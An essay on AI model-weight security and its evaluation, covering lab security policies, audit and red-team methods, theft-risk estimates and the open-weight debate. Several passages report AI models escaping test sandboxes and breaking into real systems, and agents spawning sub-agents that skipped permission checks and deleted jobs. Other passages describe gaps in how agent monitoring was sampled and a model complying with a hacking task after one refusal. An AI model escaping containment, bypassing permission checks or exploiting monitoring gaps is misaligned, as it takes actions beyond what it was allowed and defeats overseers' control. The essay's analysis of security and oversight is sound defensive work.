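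Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several new zero-days. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders too, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. An auditor would also have to ask who counts as a sophisticated insider, because the exclusion is a large one if the term covers a senior manager at a cloud company that hosts the model.

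Anthropic has loosened its main promise since 2025. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 appears only in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

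Anthropic has also raised one of the thresholds for recommending SL4. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thinks its models may already give significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

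Other changes make Anthropic easier to check. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm is to review compliance about once a year. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but points out that it still depends largely on self-reporting. GovAI also thinks an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is a fair argument for the change, but the new policy gives outsiders less to hold Anthropic to.

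### What the other developers promise

The other four companies published security terms in 2025, and any of them may have changed those terms since. The table sets them beside Anthropic's:

| Company | Version | What triggers stricter security | Protection or attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies; not sophisticated insiders or the most skilled states |
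| OpenAI | April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | The company's own standards, with no RAND level |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Critical ability levels in several fields | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations |
| Meta | February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk from hacking, or chemical and biological weapons | Access for a small team, and protection against hacking |
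| xAI | August 2025 | No separate steps | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state |

Google DeepMind's terms are the easiest to test because RAND has published a list of defenses for each security level. xAI names a kind of attacker, so a tester at least knows whom to imitate. Meta promised protection at its highest level only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so it could cite cost as a reason for leaving out a measure.

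OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to have safeguards before releasing a model with High ability and while developing one with Critical ability. It also let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards, so Anthropic's change in 2026 had a precedent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability. Holding back a release limits misuse by customers but doesn't protect the weights, which can be stolen as soon as they exist.

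### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted the time mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision.

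*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees at Anthropic moved from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay may continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic had separately paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

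A six-week delay matters in a race where, by Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is better evidence of commitment than a written policy. The company is also right to postpone before pre-training, since there are no new weights to steal yet. But it will decide for itself whether its security is good enough, and outsiders can't learn from the announcement how good that security was in November.

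### Three recent failures

Anthropic has disclosed several of its own failures in unusual detail, and these disclosures give some idea of how long a fault can last. They don't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors, which may have had similar problems and not disclosed them.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Nearly all of that time had passed before Anthropic learned of the breach. It then contained the breach within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors got no weights or customer data.

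A second fault lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for all traffic from vendors whose workers rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those vendors, made some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so no warnings reached reviewers. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it still had. The classifier flagged 62 that were not part of authorized testing, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. That is fairly reassuring, though it depends on how well the classifier works and which transcripts Anthropic had kept.

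The third failure came to light because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic then examined its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

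Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive only three months earlier. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These are the right measures against theft, and Anthropic writes that its internal security played no part in the July incidents. But in planning the drive, Anthropic had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A developer can do good security work and still miss a whole area, so an auditor should first ask what a security program leaves out.

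### Reviewing settings

The cheapest test is a configuration review. Reviewers check the actual machines to see who can read the weight files, which connections can leave the network, and whether logging is on, then compare these settings with the company's description. Software can repeat most of these checks every day. Such a review could have found the disabled filters within days of May 2025 if someone had listed vendor traffic among the systems to check.

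Reviewers can only examine systems they know about, so they may miss an old checkpoint on a forgotten server. Software may also fail to enforce correct settings, so somebody has to test it by attacking it.

### Hiring attackers

In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in, usually within agreed limits. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and often shows how much an intruder could reach from there, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is secure, because the testers may have missed something. If a network has five serious flaws and the testers have an independent 20% chance of finding each, the probability that they find none is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

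The testers should also resemble the attackers. Two people working for three weeks are closer to RAND's OC2 than to OC3, which assumes ten people working for several months. Testers should also have the best hacking models available, since criminals may have them too. In February and March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. That was enough to find several new weaknesses, and by August Anthropic had fixed only some of them.

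A company can also set a measurable target for its own testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal for them to find at least as many ways past its biological-weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. The company declared the goal met in October, three months early. Comparing its testers with outsiders is a good method, but Anthropic judged its own results, and finding ways past filters doesn't show whether model weights are stored securely.

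### Staging a theft

A staged theft tests a developer's defenses together. The security team creates a file of random numbers with the size and format of real weights, puts it in the protected store, and has testers try to steal it. The testers might use the network, a backup, a vendor's account or a physical drive. The team records how much data they take, how long it takes someone to notice, and whether anyone stops the transfer. Because the numbers are random, the company loses nothing if the theft succeeds.

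A test result can contradict a company's claim about its security. For example, a link capped at 1 megabit per second can carry at most 10.8 gigabytes a day. If testers get 30 gigabytes out in a day, either the cap doesn't work or there is a route around it. If they get nothing out, the company has learned only about the routes they tried. Guards and engineers who know about the test may be more alert than usual, so only a few managers should know the date.

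AI models can help check a developer's security. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its test environments since it developed Mythos Preview. It now asks its evaluation partners to have a model try to escape before each series of tests. The model works under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Repeating such an attempt hundreds of times takes few resources, which partly makes up for the weakness of a single test.

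### Insider exercises

An insider exercise starts with someone who already has access. A volunteer might try to copy a dummy file using an ordinary researcher's permissions, or give a colleague a poor reason for a transfer and ask them to approve it. A stranger might offer several employees money to see how many report the offer. The company should use the results to fix its procedures.

If testers send 20 unjustified copy requests and the approvers refuse them all, the true approval rate for such requests could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The exercise also can't imitate a person whose family a foreign state is threatening, or a spy who has waited years. It rarely includes the most senior administrators, who often help to plan it.

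These exercises should now include AI agents. ai.rud.is describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so the company discovered them only through the damage. It might not have noticed if they had quietly copied something instead. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked them, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

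### Searching for intruders already inside

Besides testing for ways in, a developer can search for existing intruders, on the assumption that someone has already broken in. Investigators look for unfamiliar programs, unexplained accounts, connections at odd hours, and reads of the weight files that match no approved job. They can search only the records the company kept. The engineer who stole files from Google went unnoticed for 19 months, so deleting logs after a year could have destroyed the evidence of his first uploads.

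Sampling limits the search further. One monitoring system that Anthropic described in August checked 25% of the company's agents' most consequential actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. If ten records show an attack, a random 25% sample has a 94% chance of including at least one, compared with 2% for a 0.2% sample. The recent hacking incidents all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most of the remaining internal use of agents.

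A search that finds no breach is decent evidence that criminals have not broken in, but poor evidence that a skilled state has not, because states are harder to detect. In an invented example, the chance that an intruder is present is 20% before the search. If investigators would find a criminal gang 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that one is there to about 2%. If they would find a skilled state only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%, and it could be higher if the state can alter the logs.

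### Outside audits

An audit can combine all these tests, and an outside auditor has less reason to overlook bad results. The audit's value depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, but its policy expressly excludes whether those procedures worked. A company could pass such a review by publishing every report on time while its weights were badly protected.

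Anthropic also plans outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see almost everything, and they publish their findings. These conditions are strong, but a review is compulsory only if the company concludes both that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and that the public report omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand a review at any time but had not done so when The Next Web covered the August report. The policy also asks for experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, who may know little about securing a network.

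METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. People who work there every day can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. Access to the models does not necessarily include access to the storage logs, so an official relying on these evaluators should ask which they have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include both audits and embedded evaluators. His reason, from an earlier essay quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, is that Anthropic's staff "are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in the company's own reports.

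Auditors don't yet agree on how to check an AI company's security. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance and specifications for the most demanding attack tests second in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors sell such services, but auditors do need a common method. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and two auditors using different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

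### Which levels developers have reached

No frontier developer has published an independent assessment of its security level. The best-known outside estimate comes from *Security*, a May 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force (Thiergart, 2025). She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that companies don't publish such information. Her group works with companies' security staff, so she was probably well informed, but it also campaigns for stronger security, which might make her more inclined to see gaps.

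That estimate is a year and a half old. Since then, at least Anthropic has put a lot of work into its defenses, but AI has also made attacks much cheaper. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop the most skilled states and sophisticated insiders. The company knows its own systems but can only infer how secure its competitors are. Still, this admission goes against its own interest, which makes it more credible than a claim of strong security would be, and it agrees with Thiergart's view that nobody was close to SL5.

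A RAND standard for SL3 may make such estimates easier to compare. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented it at a NIST workshop on July 22, 2026. Many of the defenses on RAND's 2024 list for that level can be interpreted in different ways, so a useful standard would specify how to test each one and what result counts as a pass. Another RAND speaker, Erich Devendorf, called his talk "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes", and asking for evidence is a good rule for anyone reading a company's security claims.

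### Testing a claim to meet SL3

Suppose a developer tells a government customer that its weights have SL3 protection. An auditor could ask for the following evidence:

| Measure | Evidence to ask for | Answer that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of every copy | The inventory, and a fresh search for large files | The search finds copies missing from the inventory |
| Few people with access | A list taken from the live system, including automated accounts | A list someone typed up for the audit |
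| Approval by several people | The last 50 approvals, and the results of unjustified requests | Approvals within seconds, or an administrator who can switch off the rule |
| Limits on outgoing data | Traffic records, and a staged theft | Exceptions that nobody can list |
| Insider-threat program | Outlines of past cases, and an exercise | Checks on new employees only |
| Two independent layers | The software and administrators behind each layer | One flaw or one person could defeat both |
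| Tests against OC3 attackers | The testers' scope, time, budget and unfixed findings | Two testers for two weeks, with insiders excluded |

The developer's inventory lists 14 copies of the weights, but the search finds a fifteenth on a backup server. Only 22 people can read the weights, but so can 180 automated accounts, and nobody can explain why 60 of those accounts have access. Approvers accept three of the 20 unjustified requests. In the staged theft, testers get 30 gigabytes out in a day through a link that is supposed to carry at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, and the alarm sounds after nine hours.

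The developer hasn't met SL3. It hasn't fully met SL2 either, because monitoring every copy is an SL2 measure. Deleting the missing copy may take an afternoon, but finding out how the extra data left could take weeks. The auditor should repeat the search and the staged theft after the repairs, because a written promise to fix a fault doesn't show that the fix works.

A developer can reasonably refuse to publish its exact data limits or network plans, but refusing to show them to an auditor bound by confidentiality is a much worse sign. Anthropic's public report lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the controls without identifying which six, so a reader can't tell whether the data limits have caveats. An auditor could find out, and so could some of the employees who receive the unredacted report.

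An employee can check part of the claim without running tests by looking at their own permissions, asking how colleagues get exceptions, and comparing the published policy with what people do on a busy day. If a researcher in the example knew that people often copied checkpoints to the backup server, they could have exposed the fifteenth copy before the audit began by reporting the practice through a channel that protected them.

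## How much risk security removes, and at what cost

A stolen model does harm only after a chain of events. Someone has to try to steal the weights and succeed. The thief then needs enough hardware and skill to run the model, and has to do harm with it that they couldn't have done otherwise. Multiplying the chances gives a rough estimate:

risk of added harm = *T* × *R* × *H*

Here *T* is the chance of at least one theft, which depends on how many operations target the developer and how likely each is to succeed. *R* is the chance that the thief can run the model, and *H* is the chance that this leads to harm beyond what the thief could have done with other tools.

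| Step | What makes it less likely |
|---|---|
| Someone attempts a theft | Prosecution, sanctions, the threat of retaliation against a state |
| The attempt succeeds | Short access lists, egress limits, confidential computing, vetting, tests of all of these |
| The thief can run the model | Keys stored apart from the weights, limits on access to chips |
| The thief does added harm | Patched software, checks on orders of dangerous biological material |

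Developers mostly work on the second step. The third is a weak obstacle to a thief who needs only one copy, because a trillion-weight model fits on a single server with eight recent GPUs. Chips matter much more to a thief who wants to run thousands of copies at once. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts, through licence requirements, Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a rule limits how much a thief can do with a stolen model but doesn't prevent the theft.

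### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 20 independent operations try to steal a developer's model over several years, and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If better security cuts each operation's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one theft falls to 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. If the thief can run the model 80% of the time, and a working copy leads to added harm 25% of the time, the risk of added harm from theft falls from 13% to 1.9%.

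The operations would not really be independent, because they would all face the same defenses. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the developer's login system has a flaw that any of the attackers could find and use. The chance of a theft then looks like this:

| | Each operation succeeds 5% of the time | Each succeeds 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No shared flaw | 64% | 9.5% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 68% | 19% |

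The shared flaw doubles the risk for the well-protected developer but barely changes it for the badly protected one. Even if every other defense were perfect, the risk couldn't fall below 10%.

Correlation can make a theft less likely. If the true average success rate is 0.5% and operations tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one theft is below 9.5%, though several thieves may then get in at once. But a developer estimating that average will probably leave out any flaw it doesn't know about.

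Developers also share suppliers, so one tampered component could expose several of them. Nevo wants the Commerce Department to map the suppliers of AI hardware and software and find parts that come from a single source. A thief who wants any frontier model can choose the developer with the weakest security. Suppose five developers have equally good models and each faces 20 operations. If each operation has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one developer loses its weights is 39%. If operations against one of the five have a 5% chance of success instead, the chance is 76%.

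### How far open-weight models lag behind

The last step of the chain depends on what the thief could download for free. Some months after the best closed models come out, companies publish open-weight models that match them, and a stolen copy then gives the thief little extra. Security therefore delays the spread of most abilities rather than preventing it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

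Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are longer for hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. Breaking into one of the simulated networks completely takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours' work for a human expert. On that network, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

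The July and October figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of Epoch's scores rest on only a few tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing models over long periods with a single fixed set is misleading.

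These estimates all start from a closed model's public release, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. If a developer finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release, a thief who steals it immediately has it for five months before the public has an equivalent. A thief who steals it four months after training has it for only one month before then. Protection therefore matters most just after training, when many developers are still testing the model and moving copies around.

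The lag may grow. The Business Times' anonymous sources said that Z.ai had missed its November date for a model of about 3 trillion weights, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, the other route to a closed model's abilities. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain how good Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was. Ball's employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion, so his doubt is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers would keep following without distillation, though perhaps more slowly.

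### What the delay is good for

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. They can use those models to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool without safeguards. If software maintainers fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 51% would be left after three months and 21% after seven, so each month of delay would meaningfully reduce the danger.

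But this works only if maintainers keep up and users install the patches. In April, maintainers had patched very few of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and a hospital that rarely updates its machines can stay exposed even after a patch is released.

A lag of three to seven months helps less against biological weapons. Governments could use the time to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and developers could test their safeguards, but stockpiling treatments or improving ventilation takes years, so that work would barely have begun.

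### The consultation on open weights and the 2024 report

Section 4.6 of the 2023 order told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and to report to the president within 270 days. NTIA ran the consultation in early 2024 and published the report that July.

NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and too little to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It judged the models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. Instead of a ban, it recommended that the government:

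1. collect evidence, including audits of closed models, whose abilities show what open models will be able to do later
2. compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each kind of risk
3. act when a threshold is crossed, possibly by restricting access to certain weights

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period because nobody can recall weights once they are published. NTIA also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor these risks and respond to many of them.

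This position was sensible in 2024, when the best open models could do little serious damage. But waiting for evidence uses up the time officials have to act. If the lag is three months and they need two to test a closed model and agree on what the results mean, they have one month left to write and enforce a rule.

### The evidence and the arguments in 2026

Open models are now good enough for both sides to cite actual cases. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again. An AISI test run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and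 the model answered. The answer doesn't prove that the instructions would work, but a closed model's developer could have blocked the request and closed the account.

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk directly before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. This is good evidence that gpt-oss added little danger at the time, although OpenAI was assessing its own product. It provides little evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026.

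The best example of a benefit of open models comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with AI, but the closed models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. Uren takes this as a reason not to ban foreign open models. Developers of closed models could fix part of the problem by refusing fewer requests from vetted defenders, but a company investigating a breach may still not want to send its logs to anyone else.

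Both sides have money at stake. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies urged the government to avoid broad restrictions on open models (Miller (2026), *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models. In December, the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). On the other side, Uren cites an Axios source who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Cheap open models threaten those companies' prices.

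Supporters of open weights also argue, as in an article at Just Security, that a ban on American releases would only send users to Chinese models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to make safer open models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for them. The argument has some merit because the best open models are already Chinese, but it doesn't show that a more dangerous American model would make anyone safer.

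MacCarthy opposes outlawing open models in general, but wants the government to test them as it tests closed ones and ban any that fail. This seems better than either a general ban or no control. The White House framework reportedly exempts open models, which is hard to defend on security grounds because publication is irreversible. MacCarthy argues that the government could enforce a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. That would stop most ordinary users, but not a determined group that has its own servers and has already downloaded the model. Testing before publication avoids this problem, at least for developers the government can reach.

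On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. The rules would therefore leave the supply of open models largely intact for now, but they would give Beijing a way to cut it off.

### What strong security costs, and who should pay

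Nevo estimates that full-scale data centers at SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. This figure includes the data centers themselves, which would also do useful computing, so it is an upper limit on the extra cost of security. He proposes starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. These would be much cheaper and could protect a model that was found to be dangerous only after training.

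Nevo, like IAPS, expects companies to spend too little on security if left alone. His example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in wartime, which does the developer no harm in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily may also fall behind competitors that don't. Those are good reasons for public money or common rules. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked partnerships between government and industry sixth in importance. They judged cheaper projects the most cost-effective, led by a shared library of security tools and guidance. A developer with little money should probably start with those projects rather than with shielded rooms.

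### Slower research

Extra approvals, isolated machines and compartmentalized work take up researchers' time. Strict vetting would also shrink the pool of eligible staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that more than a tenth of researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. A company that required clearances might lose some of its best people to one that didn't.

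Whether this is worth it depends partly on how much of its lead the developer could lose. If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and a theft would wipe out that lead, cutting the theft risk from 64% to 9.5% (the invented figures used earlier) saves an average of 1.6 months. If security slows research by 10%, the developer loses 1.2 months in a year, slightly less than it saves. At a 20% slowdown it loses 2.4 months, more than it saves, unless it also counts the harm a thief might do to others.

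Nevo proposes building the tools now and deciding later which to use. This makes sense for equipment that takes years to develop, since designing a secure chip doesn't slow anyone's experiments. It works less well for staff, who will find it hard to adopt strict rules in a few months if they have never worked under them.

### Less scrutiny and more concentrated power

Securing a model's weights makes the model harder for outsiders to study, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, needs the weights themselves. Developers can let outside researchers work through a protected interface or on the company's premises, and NTIA recommended giving independent researchers access to certain closed models. But the developer then decides who gets to examine its model. A fairer arrangement would let an independent body select the researchers and let them publish their findings,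 without details that would help a thief, since protecting weights does not justify keeping test results secret.

The worry that security could concentrate power is harder to answer. If the law requires strong security and only a few companies can afford it, those companies and the agencies that protect them may end up controlling the most capable AI. Nevo's secure data centers would belong to the government. Security against theft also doesn't restrain the executives or officials who decide how to use the model.

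One reply is that a developer can guard the weights closely and still sell access to anyone. Requiring approval from several people also makes it harder for one executive to take a private copy. Neither helps if the people in charge agree to misuse the model, so outside audits and published rules matter too. Open models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones also limit how much power the leading developers gain. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Anyone who wants strict security for closed models and an end to open ones should explain what else would limit the leading developers' power.

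### Spending against states that may get in anyway

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls security that can withstand a superpower implausible, and recommends defending against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead. Some of the experts RAND interviewed had similar doubts about SL5. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that states will get in regardless, or that stopping them would slow research too much. He considers their view reasonable, since attackers need to succeed only once and can spend enormous sums, but argues that weights are a good target to protect.

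Imperfect security can still make theft expensive. If an operation costs $10 million and succeeds half the time, a state spends an average of $20 million per successful theft. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the average is $200 million, about what Google's Gemini Ultra cost to train. The state might still pay, because stealing can be faster than training, but it would probably try less often and against fewer models. The same defenses stop criminals and insiders, who far outnumber states. Paying for SL3 is therefore easy to justify even if states can always break it. The case for SL5 depends more on how dangerous the models become.

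### Whether theft speeds up a race between countries

Some writers think theft matters most because of its effect on competition between the United States and China. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that America's investment in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be wasted if China could steal the weights or the main research secrets. A country nine months ahead could spend six months on safety tests and still be in front. If its rival steals the model, it loses that lead and may cut the tests short. Theft would do the most harm just after a model starts to speed up AI research, because the thief could use it to develop the next one.

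However, strong security could also encourage a race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning is worth less and losing is less alarming if the loser can steal the winner's model, so securing the weights gives both countries more reason to hurry. The post presents this as plausible rather than likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the same danger of theft as *Lock Down the Labs* but concludes that countries would do better to restrain themselves together than to race for a lead they might not keep. It notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.

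It is also uncertain whether such a race exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that talk of a race could push China into one. However, a government's public statements are weak evidence of its secret plans.

Securing weights probably reduces the danger if the leading country would use its lead to be careful, but may increase it if the country would use its lead to dominate. Security alone can't determine how the country will use its lead. An agreement between the United States and China would help, and protecting weights from criminals and terrorists is a possible place to start. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that both sides worry about theft. Chinese AI companies mentioned the risk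 in an industry report as early as 2021, and Tencent has since published its measures for protecting weights. The two governments could compare such defenses without showing each other their models, though each would have to assume the other might use what it learned to plan a theft.
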